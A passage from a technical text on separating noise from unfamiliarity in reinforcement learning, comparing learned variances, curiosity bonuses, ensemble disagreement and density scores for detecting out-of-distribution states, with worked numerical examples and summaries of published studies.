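Even a correct σ gives misleading probabilities if the errors are not normally distributed. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often than the normal distribution does. The table compares the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution of the same standard deviation, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

| Size of z | Share at least this large, normal | Share at least this large, Laplace |
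|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23% | 18% |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 70 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |
| 6 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 4,800 |

A designer who assumed normal errors and set the threshold at 4 standard deviations would expect one false alarm in 16,000 steps. Laplace errors would produce about 55 times as many.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of distributions that includes both. Its density is

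p(δ) = β / (2αΓ(1/β)) × exp(−(|δ|/α)^β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The scale α stretches the curve, and the shape β determines its tails. A β of 2 gives the normal distribution and a β of 1 the Laplace distribution, while very large values approach a uniform distribution, which has no tails at all. The variance is

σ² = α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β)

A network can output β for each state and action, as it would output a variance.

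Kim and colleagues plotted the TD errors of agents in simulated control tasks and found heavier tails than a normal distribution has, especially late in training. But the plots pool errors from many states, and pooling errors with different spreads creates heavy tails by itself. If errors were normal in every state, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of the states and 5 in the other half, the pooled errors would have an excess kurtosis of about 2.6. Excess kurtosis measures tail weight and is 0 for a normal distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. Before attributing large errors to heavy tails, a designer should divide each error by its own σ and look at the distribution of z.

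The version that Kim and colleagues tested is also less flexible than the full formula. They fixed α at 1 and let the network learn only β, because learning both slowed the agents' progress. One number therefore controls both the spread and the tails. Even if the real noise were normal, a standard deviation of 5 would require a β of about 0.6, which gives tails far heavier than Laplace's. This may be acceptable for training an agent, where the method improved results in several tasks and had little or mixed effect in others, but a detector needs a σ that can vary independently of the tails.

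The family is also symmetric, so it cannot represent the cliff path, where the rare large errors are all negative. Learned quantiles can capture this skew, and quantiles exist even when a distribution's tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite and z is meaningless. A simpler option is to keep z as a score and set its threshold using held-out normal data, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

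### Subtracting predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a learned variance against the noisy-TV problem, in which unpredictable pictures trap a curious agent. Their agents have a dynamics model that predicts the mean and the variance of each part of the next observation. The curiosity bonus is the squared prediction error minus the predicted variance, averaged over the parts of the observation:

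bonus = average of [ (s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂² ]

Here ŝ′ is the predicted observation, σ̂² is the predicted variance and η sets how much of that variance to subtract. For pure static, the squared error averages σ², so at η = 1 the average bonus is zero once the network has learned the variance.

A first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the new bonus ended up about equal for both.

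In the next test, agents explored grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action turned on a "television" that filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Both kinds of curious agent visited more states than an agent with no bonus when there was no television. Adding it made the ordinary curious agent visit far fewer states but had almost no effect on the aleatoric mapping agent. In the video games Mario and Space Invaders, where the television showed random photographs, the aleatoric mapping agents again did best. Two other curiosity methods, including random network distillation, beat them in the games without the television. Most of these results are learning curves from five runs.

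In the game Bank Heist, banks reappear in random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and returns, and an ordinary curious agent learned to go in and out continually. The agent that subtracted predicted variance covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, because going in and out happened to earn points.

These agents only needed the bonus for noise to average near zero, which is easier than judging a single error. When σ is 1, subtracting the variance from the square of an error of 6 leaves 36 − 1 = 35. When σ is 5, an error of 7.75 also leaves 35, but normally distributed noise produces an error at least that large about 12% of the time. Subtraction corrects the average but not the fluctuations around it, so an alarm should use division instead.

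The learned variances were not always on the right scale either. The training loss weighted its log-variance term by λ, so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the mean squared error divided by λ. In the grid worlds λ was 0.1, so the output that minimized the loss was ten times the true variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose such settings partly by how well the agents explored with and without the television. A detector that used these variances would compute z values about three times too small.

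### Checking whether errors shrink

Another approach is to track how errors change as the model learns. Errors caused by missing data shrink with experience, but the errors in case A are as large after a thousand visits as at the start.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* turns this into a curiosity bonus called Learning Progress Monitoring. Alongside the dynamics model, it trains an error model g, which predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

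bonus = g(o, a) − log(MSE)

where o is the observation, a is the action and MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. The error model learns from a queue of recent errors, also on a log scale. If an update cuts the typical squared error from 4 to 1, the bonus is about log 4, or 1.4. If the error comes from static, it is about the same before and after the update, so the bonus averages roughly zero. Using the expected earlier error matters, because a single earlier error could be unusually small by chance and make real progress look negative.

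On the same digit pairs, the bonus for both the random and the predictable pairs reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping method needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds of pair different bonuses. A harder test used MountainCar, in which a car on a hillside has a position and a velocity. The researchers divided the possible combinations of the two into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

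| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it had also covered less than some rivals without noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation across the five runs. Aleatoric mapping dropped steeply, whereas Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported that it was nearly immune to noise. The designers of a competing method ran this comparison, and they used a different task, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general. It does show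 that subtracting a predicted variance does not guarantee protection from noise.

*Curiosity-Critic* estimates the error that will remain when learning is complete. A second network, the critic φ, learns to predict the error of the dynamics model just after each update. The bonus is the error before the update minus the critic's estimate:

bonus = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

Two older schemes are special cases of this method. Setting φ to zero gives the ordinary prediction-error bonus, and replacing φ with the single error measured after the update gives the scheme from 1991. The critic averages over many such measurements and generalizes across similar states.

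In the half-random, half-learnable grid, the critic's estimate of the noise in the random cells came within 5% of the true level by step 400, about 1% of the way through training. The dynamics model's final error on the learnable half was 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent that knew the true noise level in advance and 2.35 for one that moved at random. The 1991 scheme did worse than random movement. The task was a small grid, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on anything with a more complicated view.

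For about the first 500 steps, the critic's estimate also rose for the learnable cells, because the model's errors there were still large. A detector that used the estimate then would have counted errors the model could still learn to remove as noise. Even a fully trained critic predicts the error that this particular model cannot remove, including error from a network that is too small.

Both methods were built to guide exploration, not to raise alarms, and both need a model that is still learning. A frozen agent's errors do not shrink, whatever their cause. This leaves only the learned estimate of the usual error, which has the same role and weaknesses as σ. A designer could freeze the policy and let a separate model keep learning, but would then have to wait to see whether the error falls. Some shifts would never produce a falling error. For example, if rewards become noisier around the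 same mean, a model of the mean has nothing new to learn.

### Unfamiliar states

The most serious weakness of a learned variance is that it is unreliable away from the training data. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, shows this with a network that turns points on a plane into small pictures of handwritten digits and predicts a variance for each picture. At the training points the variances were sensible, with high values along the edges of the pen strokes. But the variance was lowest in a corner of the plane far from any data, where it should have been highest.

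*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains why. Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, compute a function made of linear pieces, and the training data determine where the pieces meet. There are no more bends beyond the edge of the data, so the last piece continues indefinitely at whatever slope it has.

As a result, z can be very large or very small. Suppose a robot's network outputs log σ², and that σ is 5 at the edge of the hall where the robot trained. If the last piece slopes down by 0.5 per metre, σ is 0.41 ten metres outside the hall, and an error of 6 gives a z of about 15. If it slopes up by the same amount, σ is 61 and z is 0.1. The data from inside the hall might fit both slopes equally well.

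A small z in an unfamiliar state is therefore no evidence that the error is noise. In case B, the reward is always 10 and the estimate is 5. If the network extrapolated a σ of 5, z would be 1 on the first visit, the same as for an ordinary fluctuation in case A. Case C is no easier, because its TD error is only −0.4 and z would reach 4 only if σ were 0.1 or less. Held-out data from the same hall do not solve the problem.

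Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their variance estimates may fail on unfamiliar data, and Kim and colleagues list distribution shift among the conditions they did not test. A detector therefore needs separate evidence that a state is familiar before it attributes an error to noise. In the thesis's digit example, a better guide to familiarity came from sampling many networks that all fitted the training data and measuring how much their predictions varied. The predictions varied little near the training data and more at points farther away. Some methods check for this variation with as few as two networks.

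## Measuring unfamiliarity by ensemble disagreement

Networks that fit the same training data can still differ in their predictions on inputs far from that data. Ensemble disagreement therefore measures unfamiliarity by the variance among several networks' predictions. It depends only on the state and the action, so a robot can compute it before acting, even if it never receives a reward.

### Why the members agree where data are plentiful

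An ordinary value network learns the average target for each state and action. In case A, where the reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the average of 400 rewards typically lies within about 0.25 of the true mean. Each ensemble member therefore learns a value near 10, so the members agree even though none of them can predict the next reward.

Each member of the ensemble is a network that starts from random weights. In an unfamiliar state, no data have corrected the differences between members, so each member's prediction depends on its starting weights and on how it extrapolates from other states. The table gives made-up estimates from three members for the three one-step cases and for a familiar state whose reward was always 10 and has now dropped to 5.

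| Case | Estimates | Variance | TD error of the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, noisy reward | 9.7, 10.0, 10.3 | 0.09 | About 5 in either direction |
| B: unfamiliar, reward always 10 | −2, 5, 12 | 49 | +5 |
| C: unfamiliar, no reward will ever come | 10, 40, 70 | 900 | −0.4 |
| Familiar, reward has dropped to 5 | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 0.01 | −5 |

Disagreement separates case A from case B and reveals case C, which the size of the TD error cannot do. As the last row shows, disagreement does not detect changed rewards, so Mittag and colleagues treat it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete anomaly score.

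### Making the members differ

The simplest ensemble is several networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. These networks may still make the same mistakes. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that members with identical starting weights would not disagree, however wrong they were. A shared design and learning rule can also reduce disagreement, though to a lesser degree.

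Ensemble members trained on the same data can also agree on an unreliable estimate. Suppose the agent has visited the state in case A only four times and received rewards of 4, 9, 12 and 17. Every member that fits these rewards learns their average, 10.5. But the average of four such rewards has a standard deviation of 2.5, so a different four rewards could have led all the members to agree on 8 or 13.

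The bootstrap, an old statistical method, reproduces this chance variation by training each member on a different random part of the data. For example, the six possible pairs of the four rewards have averages of 6.5, 8, 10.5, 10.5, 13 and 14.5, with a standard deviation of 2.7, close to the correct 2.5. In deep Q-learning, the software attaches a mask to each recorded step, a row of random yes-or-no entries that determines which members train on that step.

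Disagreement among the members depends on the share of the data that each one receives. If each member averages a random share p of the rewards, the variance among the members is about (1 − p)/p times the correct value. It is correct at p = 0.5, four times the correct value at p = 0.2, and zero at p = 1, where any remaining disagreement comes from the starting weights.

Training ten full networks takes a lot of computation, so many agents use one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a member of the ensemble. Osband and colleagues introduced this design for exploration in 2016. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues timed such an agent on the game Pong against a similar agent without an ensemble. Each training iteration took 12% longer on a graphics processor and 60% longer on an ordinary processor.

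Sharing layers also reduces accuracy. If the shared layers convert an unfamiliar state into nearly the same internal signals as a familiar one, the heads will probably agree. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result. If the members differ only in their last layer, their estimates of value uncertainty are biased in all but small problems, because one layer has too few weights to represent the uncertainty in every state.

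A random prior function makes false agreement less likely. Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to the output of its own fixed random network. Suppose the random networks output 3, −2 and 6 in a familiar state where the correct value is 10. The trained networks then learn to output 7, 12 and 4, so all three sums are 10. In an unfamiliar state, the random networks might output −4, 5 and 1. The trained networks have had no data from which to learn to offset these numbers, so the sums usually differ.

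Dropout is an alternative that takes less computation because it needs only one network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the prediction, and repeats this perhaps ten times with different selections. The variance among the predictions is the measure of disagreement. The method's main weakness is that this variance may not shrink as the network learns from more data, because the random switching continues.

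### Separating disagreement from noise with two networks

An ensemble of ordinary value networks measures disagreement but not noise. Clements and colleagues estimate both from two networks that each output quantiles of the return, as in distributional reinforcement learning. Let yᵢ be a network's estimate of quantile i. If both the network θ and the quantile i are chosen at random, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

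Var(y) = Eᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ)] + Varᵢ(E_θ[yᵢ])

The first part, which is epistemic, is the variance among networks for a given quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The second part, which is aleatoric, is the variance across quantiles after each quantile is averaged over all networks. It measures the spread of the return in the networks' average prediction. The split works for the same reason as the split of the squared TD error. For each quantile, the networks' deviations from their average cancel, so the cross term is zero.

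Averaging over all the networks that fit the data is impossible in practice, but two networks, A and B, are enough for an estimate. If mᵢ is the average of quantile i over all these networks, then the two networks' values for that quantile are Aᵢ = mᵢ + aᵢ and Bᵢ = mᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are independent errors that average to zero.

- **Epistemic variance.** The difference Aᵢ − Bᵢ equals aᵢ − bᵢ, because mᵢ cancels. Its expected square is twice the variance among networks. Half the mean squared difference between matching quantiles is therefore the right estimate.
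- **Aleatoric variance.** The covariance of the two lists of quantiles contains the variance of mᵢ, plus terms that involve the errors. Those terms average zero because the errors of A and B are independent, so only the variance of mᵢ remains.

Two pairs of networks with three quantiles each show the arithmetic.

| Network A | Network B | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
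| 8, 10, 12 | 9, 11, 13 | 0.5 | 2.67 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 14, 15, 16 | 60.8 | 1.33 |

In the first row, every difference is 1, so half their mean square is 0.5. Both lists deviate from their own means by −2, 0 and 2, so the covariance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The two networks predict nearly the same noisy return. In the second row, the differences are 12, 11 and 10, so half their mean square is (144 + 121 + 100)/6 = 60.8. The covariance is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33. Each network predicts a fairly certain return, but the two predictions are far apart.

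The variance of one network's quantiles is a poor substitute for the covariance because it includes that network's own errors, which make it too high on average. Clements and colleagues compared the two measures on the windy cliff path, using agents that avoided noisy actions. The agent that used one network's variance overestimated the noise, took longer to settle on the safe detour and fell more often over 30 runs.

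Two networks still give an imprecise estimate in any single state. The proof that the estimate becomes precise as the number of quantiles grows assumes that a network's errors at different quantiles are uncorrelated. But B is higher than A at every quantile in both rows of the table, which suggests that the errors are correlated. If each network had a single normally distributed error that shifted all its quantiles together, fifty quantiles would be no better than one, and the estimate from two networks would fall below a tenth of the true epistemic variance about a quarter of the time. With ten networks, that would happen less than once in a thousand cases.

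Clements and colleagues looked for such correlations in a small curve-fitting problem. A single network with 20 outputs estimated uncertainty poorly when its layers had 10 units each, but with 100 units per layer, its estimates were close to those of an ensemble of 20 separate networks.

Ensemble disagreement can also miss unfamiliarity when the networks learn from TD targets, because both networks train on the same target, which includes the agent's value estimate for the next state. Suppose a familiar state always leads, without reward, to an unfamiliar one that the agent wrongly values at 40. At γ = 0.99, both networks learn a value of 39.6 for the familiar state and agree. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about the one-step target, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge, so it may stay low until the agent reaches the unfamiliar state.

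### How noise leaks into disagreement

The formula separates the two parts, but noise still affects the epistemic part when data are scarce. If the reward has a standard deviation of σ, its average over n visits has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and ensemble members trained on bootstrapped data should disagree by about that much.

| Standard deviation of the reward | Visits | Standard deviation of the estimated mean | Epistemic variance divided by noise variance |
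|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The ensemble's disagreement is the same for the noisy state after 100 visits and the quiet state after four. This is correct as a measure of uncertainty about the average reward, since the agent is equally unsure of it in both states. But a detector of unfamiliar states should treat the two differently, and it can't do that with a threshold on disagreement alone.

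Dividing by the noise variance solves the problem in this simple setting, because the ratio is 1/n whatever the noise. For the two pairs of networks above, the ratios are 0.19 and 46. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use the same ratio to decide which past experiences an agent should learn from again. Many agents store their experiences and replay those with the largest TD errors most often, which wastes effort on noise. The proposed replacement gives each experience the priority

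½ log(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)

which is the information that one more sample would provide about the mean if everything were normally distributed.

They tested it on a choice between five options that all had a mean reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Replay based on the TD error oversampled the noisiest options and undersampled the most stable one. With the new priority, the agent learned about as well as with one based on the true distance between each estimate and the correct mean, which an agent normally cannot know. On 57 Atari games, it also had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that prioritized by TD error, although with only three runs per game. These tests measured learning, not detection, but they show the ratio can separate noise from missing knowledge well enough to be useful.

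The ratio is less useful in unfamiliar states because the noise estimate is unreliable there. Suppose the networks in the second row had extrapolated much wider distributions, with quantiles of −16, 4 and 24 for A and 5, 15 and 25 for B. Their middle quantiles are the same as before. The epistemic variance rises to 94, but the aleatoric variance rises to 133, so the ratio falls from 46 to 0.7. A detector should therefore record the disagreement itself as well as the ratio.

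Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the squared distance between the target and the ensemble's average prediction to the epistemic variance, to catch mistakes that all members share. This helps in replay, where the agent revisits each experience many times. On a single step, however, the added term is the squared TD error of the average prediction, so a lucky reward of 15 in case A would add 25 to a score meant to exclude noise. Keeping disagreement and the standardised error as separate scores is safer for a detector.

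### Two tests with opposite results

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) tested whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar states. The agent learned to cross a 12 × 4 grid divided by a wall, always from a start in the left half to a target in the right half. It lost a point per step and gained 100 at the target. The test mirrored the task, so the agent started on the right and the target was on the left.

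They compared two kinds of dropout with two kinds of bootstrap ensemble, one with a random prior function and one without. Each ensemble had ten heads, and each head trained on about a fifth of the data. Over 10,000 training episodes, the bootstrap methods' disagreement fell in the familiar task and stayed higher in the mirrored one. The prior function widened the gap. Dropout was unreliable because its disagreement sometimes rose with training and, at some stages, was higher in the familiar task than in the mirrored one.

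In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues turned the measure into a detector that flagged a step when the disagreement was more than one standard deviation above its training average. They tested it on LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing, by moving the landing pad progressively further from its training position. Detection generally improved with distance. The best ensemble, which used a prior function, reached an F1 score of 0.903 at the greatest distance. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar steps that the detector flags. The score is good, but a detector that flags every step would already score 0.67 if half of the steps were unfamiliar.

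In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm. They then replaced every observation with random numbers unrelated to the agent's actions. Measured by AUROC, ensembles and dropout both detected the change poorly, while two models that account for distance from the training data or its density did very well. The ensembles' disagreement also did not fall reliably during training.

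The two groups did not test the same thing, and several differences could explain the conflict.

| | Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2019 | Charpentier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | The same objects in new places | Random numbers |
| Ensemble | Ten heads with masks, with or without a prior function | Independent networks |
| What each member learns | A value | A mean and a variance, with the Gaussian loss |
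| Evidence | Average disagreement per episode | AUROC for individual states and actions |

The mirrored grid probably favours ensembles. The network receives a separate input for every square that could contain the target. The target was never on the left during training, so the inputs for those squares were always zero and training could not adjust their weights. When the target appears there, those weights affect the predictions while still at their random initial values. In CartPole, by contrast, every input is active during training, and some of the random numbers may fall within the normal range, so the networks may extrapolate smoothly and agree.

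The Gaussian loss may have hurt the independent networks, because a network corrects its mean more slowly when it predicts a high variance. Their disagreement may also have grown simply because values grow as an agent improves. If the networks' estimates always differ by 5%, the variance across them grows 100-fold when the average value rises from 10 to 100.

The measures of success also differ. Averages can look clearly separated in a graph even when the individual scores overlap heavily. For normally distributed scores whose means are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is only 0.76.

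Neither group tested whether its detectors could tell noise from unfamiliarity. Sedlmeier and colleagues used deterministic rewards in both of their studies, and in 2019 they named random environments as a next step. Charpentier and colleagues used random observations that were meant to be unfamiliar, so high scores for them were correct. The two groups' experiments do show that knowing only that a detector uses an ensemble gives little indication of whether it will work.

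### Comparing TD errors instead of values

Flennerhag and colleagues measure disagreement in a way that removes the reward's randomness from the score. They take one recorded step and compute the TD error separately with each member's value estimates. The measure, which they call temporal difference uncertainty, is the standard deviation of these errors:

σ = standard deviation over members k of [ r + γVₖ(s′) − Qₖ(s, a) ]

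Every ensemble member receives the same reward r, so r shifts all their TD errors equally and leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose three members estimate the value of the current state and action at 18, 20 and 25, and the value of the next state at 20, 19 and 24. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the TD errors are +1, −1.9 and −2.4, and their standard deviation is 1.84. A lucky reward of 6 would raise the errors to +6, +3.1 and +2.6, but their standard deviation would still be 1.84.

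The method was designed for exploration, where the agent receives a bonus proportional to σ. It helps there because it cancels errors that persist from one state to the next.

The same cancellation is a serious drawback for a detector, as case C shows. Suppose the three members in that case assign 10, 40 and 70 to the current state and the same values to the next one. Their value estimates have a standard deviation of 30, but their TD errors are −0.1, −0.4 and −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A detector based on the spread of the TD errors would therefore miss the large uncertainty about the state's value that ordinary disagreement would reveal.

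The reward also cancels out of the spread when it has changed permanently. If a reward that was always 10 drops to 5, each member's TD error falls by 5 and the spread stays the same. This measure therefore cannot replace the standardised error, and is most useful alongside it, because it shows how much of a surprising TD error could come from the value estimates for the states before and after the step.

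### Training the members to disagree

Since disagreement does not always appear where it should, a designer can train for it. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this with a method called UARL. It uses an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate Q(s, a) for an agent with a separate policy network. The critics learn accurate values from normal simulations. They also train on simulations with altered physics, such as a heavier robot, where an extra penalty discourages small TD errors:

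penalty = exp(−δ² / 2d²)

Here δ is a critic's TD error and d is 0.01. The penalty is 1 when the error is zero and nearly 0 once the error exceeds 0.03. To avoid the penalty, each critic has to move away from its target on the altered data. The critics can all move in the same direction, so their disagreement still depends on their different starting weights.

Danesh and colleagues tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by changing its mass. They widened the range of familiar masses in stages, up to ten times the original, and measured the critics' variance over 100 episodes. With UARL, the variance was consistently low for familiar masses and high for unfamiliar ones. Earlier methods based on several critics were less dependable, and some separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at one stage but failed to at the next.

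The alarm threshold is hard to reproduce from the description. The main text puts it at the 5th percentile of the variances in familiar episodes, which would flag 95% of those episodes. A figure caption instead describes a 95% interval.

They also used the variance to decide when a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. They first recorded ten runs of the robot under a safe default policy. The critics had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, and their variance on these recordings was above the threshold. After the researchers widened the range to 3 kg and continued training, the variance fell below the threshold. The new policy then walked on concrete, carpet and terrazzo for 60 seconds at a time with a 3 kg load and did not fail. These trials support the decision to accept the new policy, but they do not show that the rejected one would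 have failed.

Danesh and colleagues argue that the critics' variance will reveal a change in the physics because such a change alters the correct values. This does not necessarily follow, because the critics' disagreement responds to altered physics only once the robot reaches unfamiliar states. The critics had also been trained to disagree about altered masses before the test, so the results are better evidence about shifts that a designer has anticipated than about unexpected ones.

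### Does the signal vanish with enough data?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that with unlimited training data, epistemic uncertainty would be zero even for inputs that are still unfamiliar, so it cannot be a measure of unfamiliarity.

One experiment used an image classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier kept the features from an existing network and estimated epistemic uncertainty only in a final linear layer. With more training data, this uncertainty shrank and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it performed close to a single model with no epistemic uncertainty.

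The argument depends on whether more of the same data can settle the predictions everywhere. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) states that the variance of the predictions vanishes if the data leave only one possible function. A straight-line model meets this condition. A million points on the left half of a graph determine the line's slope and height almost exactly, so its predictions on the right half also barely vary, even if the real curve bends there. A linear layer on fixed features behaves similarly. A more flexible model that fits the left half perfectly can still predict almost anything on the right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) accordingly holds that epistemic uncertainty vanishes where there are data but can remain large at out-of-distribution inputs.

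Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the strongest version of this reply, using an example in which epistemic uncertainty remains after unlimited data of one kind, even though a single observation of another kind would remove it. A hidden coin toss determines what happens in the second of two rooms, while outcomes in the first are random and unrelated to the toss. However long an agent trains in the first room, it learns nothing about the second, and its uncertainty there stays at the maximum until it visits that room once.

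The reply defends epistemic uncertainty but not necessarily the use of ensembles to measure it, because Young also shows that disagreement between ensemble members can vanish while the uncertainty remains. In a noisier version of the example, the coin toss determines whether an outcome in the second room has a probability of 10% or 90%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks for a setting in which models learn from many such problems, each with its own coin toss. The best single prediction is 50%, and every member learned it. To represent the uncertainty, half of the members would have had to predict 10% and the other half 90%. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, on a scale where a fair coin toss has 0.693, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

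An agent that trains across many randomised simulations may be in a similar position. If it cannot observe the robot's mass, every ensemble member can learn the same value estimate, averaged over all the masses. The members will then agree even though none of them has the right value for the particular robot being used.

Young analyses a linear model with more weights than data points, trained on a single dataset. The disagreement there equals the variance of the starting weights multiplied by the squared length of the part of the input outside the directions present in the data. Doubling the size of the starting weights therefore quadruples the disagreement, even though the agent has learned the same things, so the disagreement is not an absolute measure of uncertainty. It can still rank states, at least in this model, because rescaling the starting weights multiplies every state's score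 by the same factor. A threshold set with the same ensemble would also remain valid.

Li and colleagues are therefore right that disagreement can fade as training continues, but they do not show that it must. A designer can check whether it fades by reserving some states that the agent never trains on, such as those in a mirrored map, and measuring disagreement on them throughout training. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid, the bootstrap ensembles still separated the mirrored states from the training states after 10,000 episodes. The result might differ with much more training or a less convenient set of inputs.

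## Measuring unfamiliarity by the density of past data

A density score measures how common a state was in training. The designer records states under normal conditions, fits a statistical model to them, and scores each new state by how poorly it fits the model. The calculation ignores the reward, so a randomly high or low reward cannot trigger an alarm directly. It can trigger one indirectly if the observation includes the reward, as when a video game shows the score on screen, or if the agent reacts to the reward by moving into unfamiliar states.

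### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest description of past states is a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a state with features x is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, it also accounts for their correlations.

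Take a robot whose two features are the speeds of its left and right wheels, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot mostly drives straight, so the speeds have a correlation of 0.9. Inverting the matrix gives

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂) / 0.19

| State | Calculation | d² | Share of normal states at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5 − 4.05) / 0.19 | 2.4 | 31% |
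| (1.5, −1.5) | (4.5 + 4.05) / 0.19 | 45 | 1 in 6 billion |

The last column assumes that the features are normally distributed. Each coordinate is ordinary on its own, because a normal feature is at least 1.5 standard deviations from its mean 13% of the time, but the wheels almost never turned at such different speeds in training. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where both speeds rise together and only 0.1 in the direction where they move apart. Both states have a squared Euclidean distance of 4.5 from the mean, and dividing this by the variance in each state's direction gives the two results.

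Dividing by a small variance is risky when the designer has estimated it from little data. If two sensors nearly duplicate each other, a tiny mismatch between them can produce a very large distance. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a constant λ to every feature's variance before inverting the matrix. With λ = 0.1, the unusual state's distance falls from 45 to 22.5, while the ordinary state's distance hardly changes.

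### Kernel density estimation

A mean and a covariance describe a single cluster of data. If a robot trained in two separate halls, the mean of its positions lies between them, perhaps inside a wall. The Mahalanobis distance there is zero, even though the robot has no data from that point.

Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on every recorded state and adding up the bumps. For n recorded states with d features each, the estimated density is

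p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the bump, often a normal curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. The score is −log p̂(x), so a rare state gets a high score. In practice the software adds a tiny constant to the density so that the logarithm stays finite.

Suppose the robot's recorded positions along a line were −10, −9, 9 and 10 metres.

| Position | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Kernel score, h = 1 | Kernel score, h = 10 |
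|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5, inside a hall | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.76 |
| 0, between the halls | 0 | 42 | 3.67 |

With a bandwidth of 1 metre, the kernel score correctly marks the gap as unfamiliar. With a bandwidth of 10 metres, the bumps from both halls overlap in the gap, which again looks slightly more familiar than the halls. The designer can choose the bandwidth that gives held-out normal states the highest density.

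No bandwidth works well with many features, because the data become too sparse. About 38% of normally distributed values lie within half a standard deviation of the mean. With eight independent features, only about 1 state in 2,200 is that close to the mean in all of them, and with 45 features practically none is. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the kernel score outperformed Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander, which has eight features, but not on a simulated humanoid with 45, where the kernel score's AUROC was 0.67 and Mahalanobis distance's was 0.96. The kernel score was also about a thousand times slower, at 38 microseconds per step compared with 0.04, because it compares each new state with many stored ones.

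High-dimensional densities can mislead even when the estimate is exact. With 50 independent standard normal features, the density is highest where every feature equals its mean, but almost no real state is near that point. The squared distance from that point averages 50 for ordinary states, and 95% of them lie between 32 and 71. If a faulty sensor reports the average value for every feature, the squared distance is 0, so the state looks more familiar than any the agent has visited. An alarm for unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones would catch this fault. Compressing the features before estimating the density also helps, but it can discard the feature that has changed.

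### Random network distillation as a familiarity score

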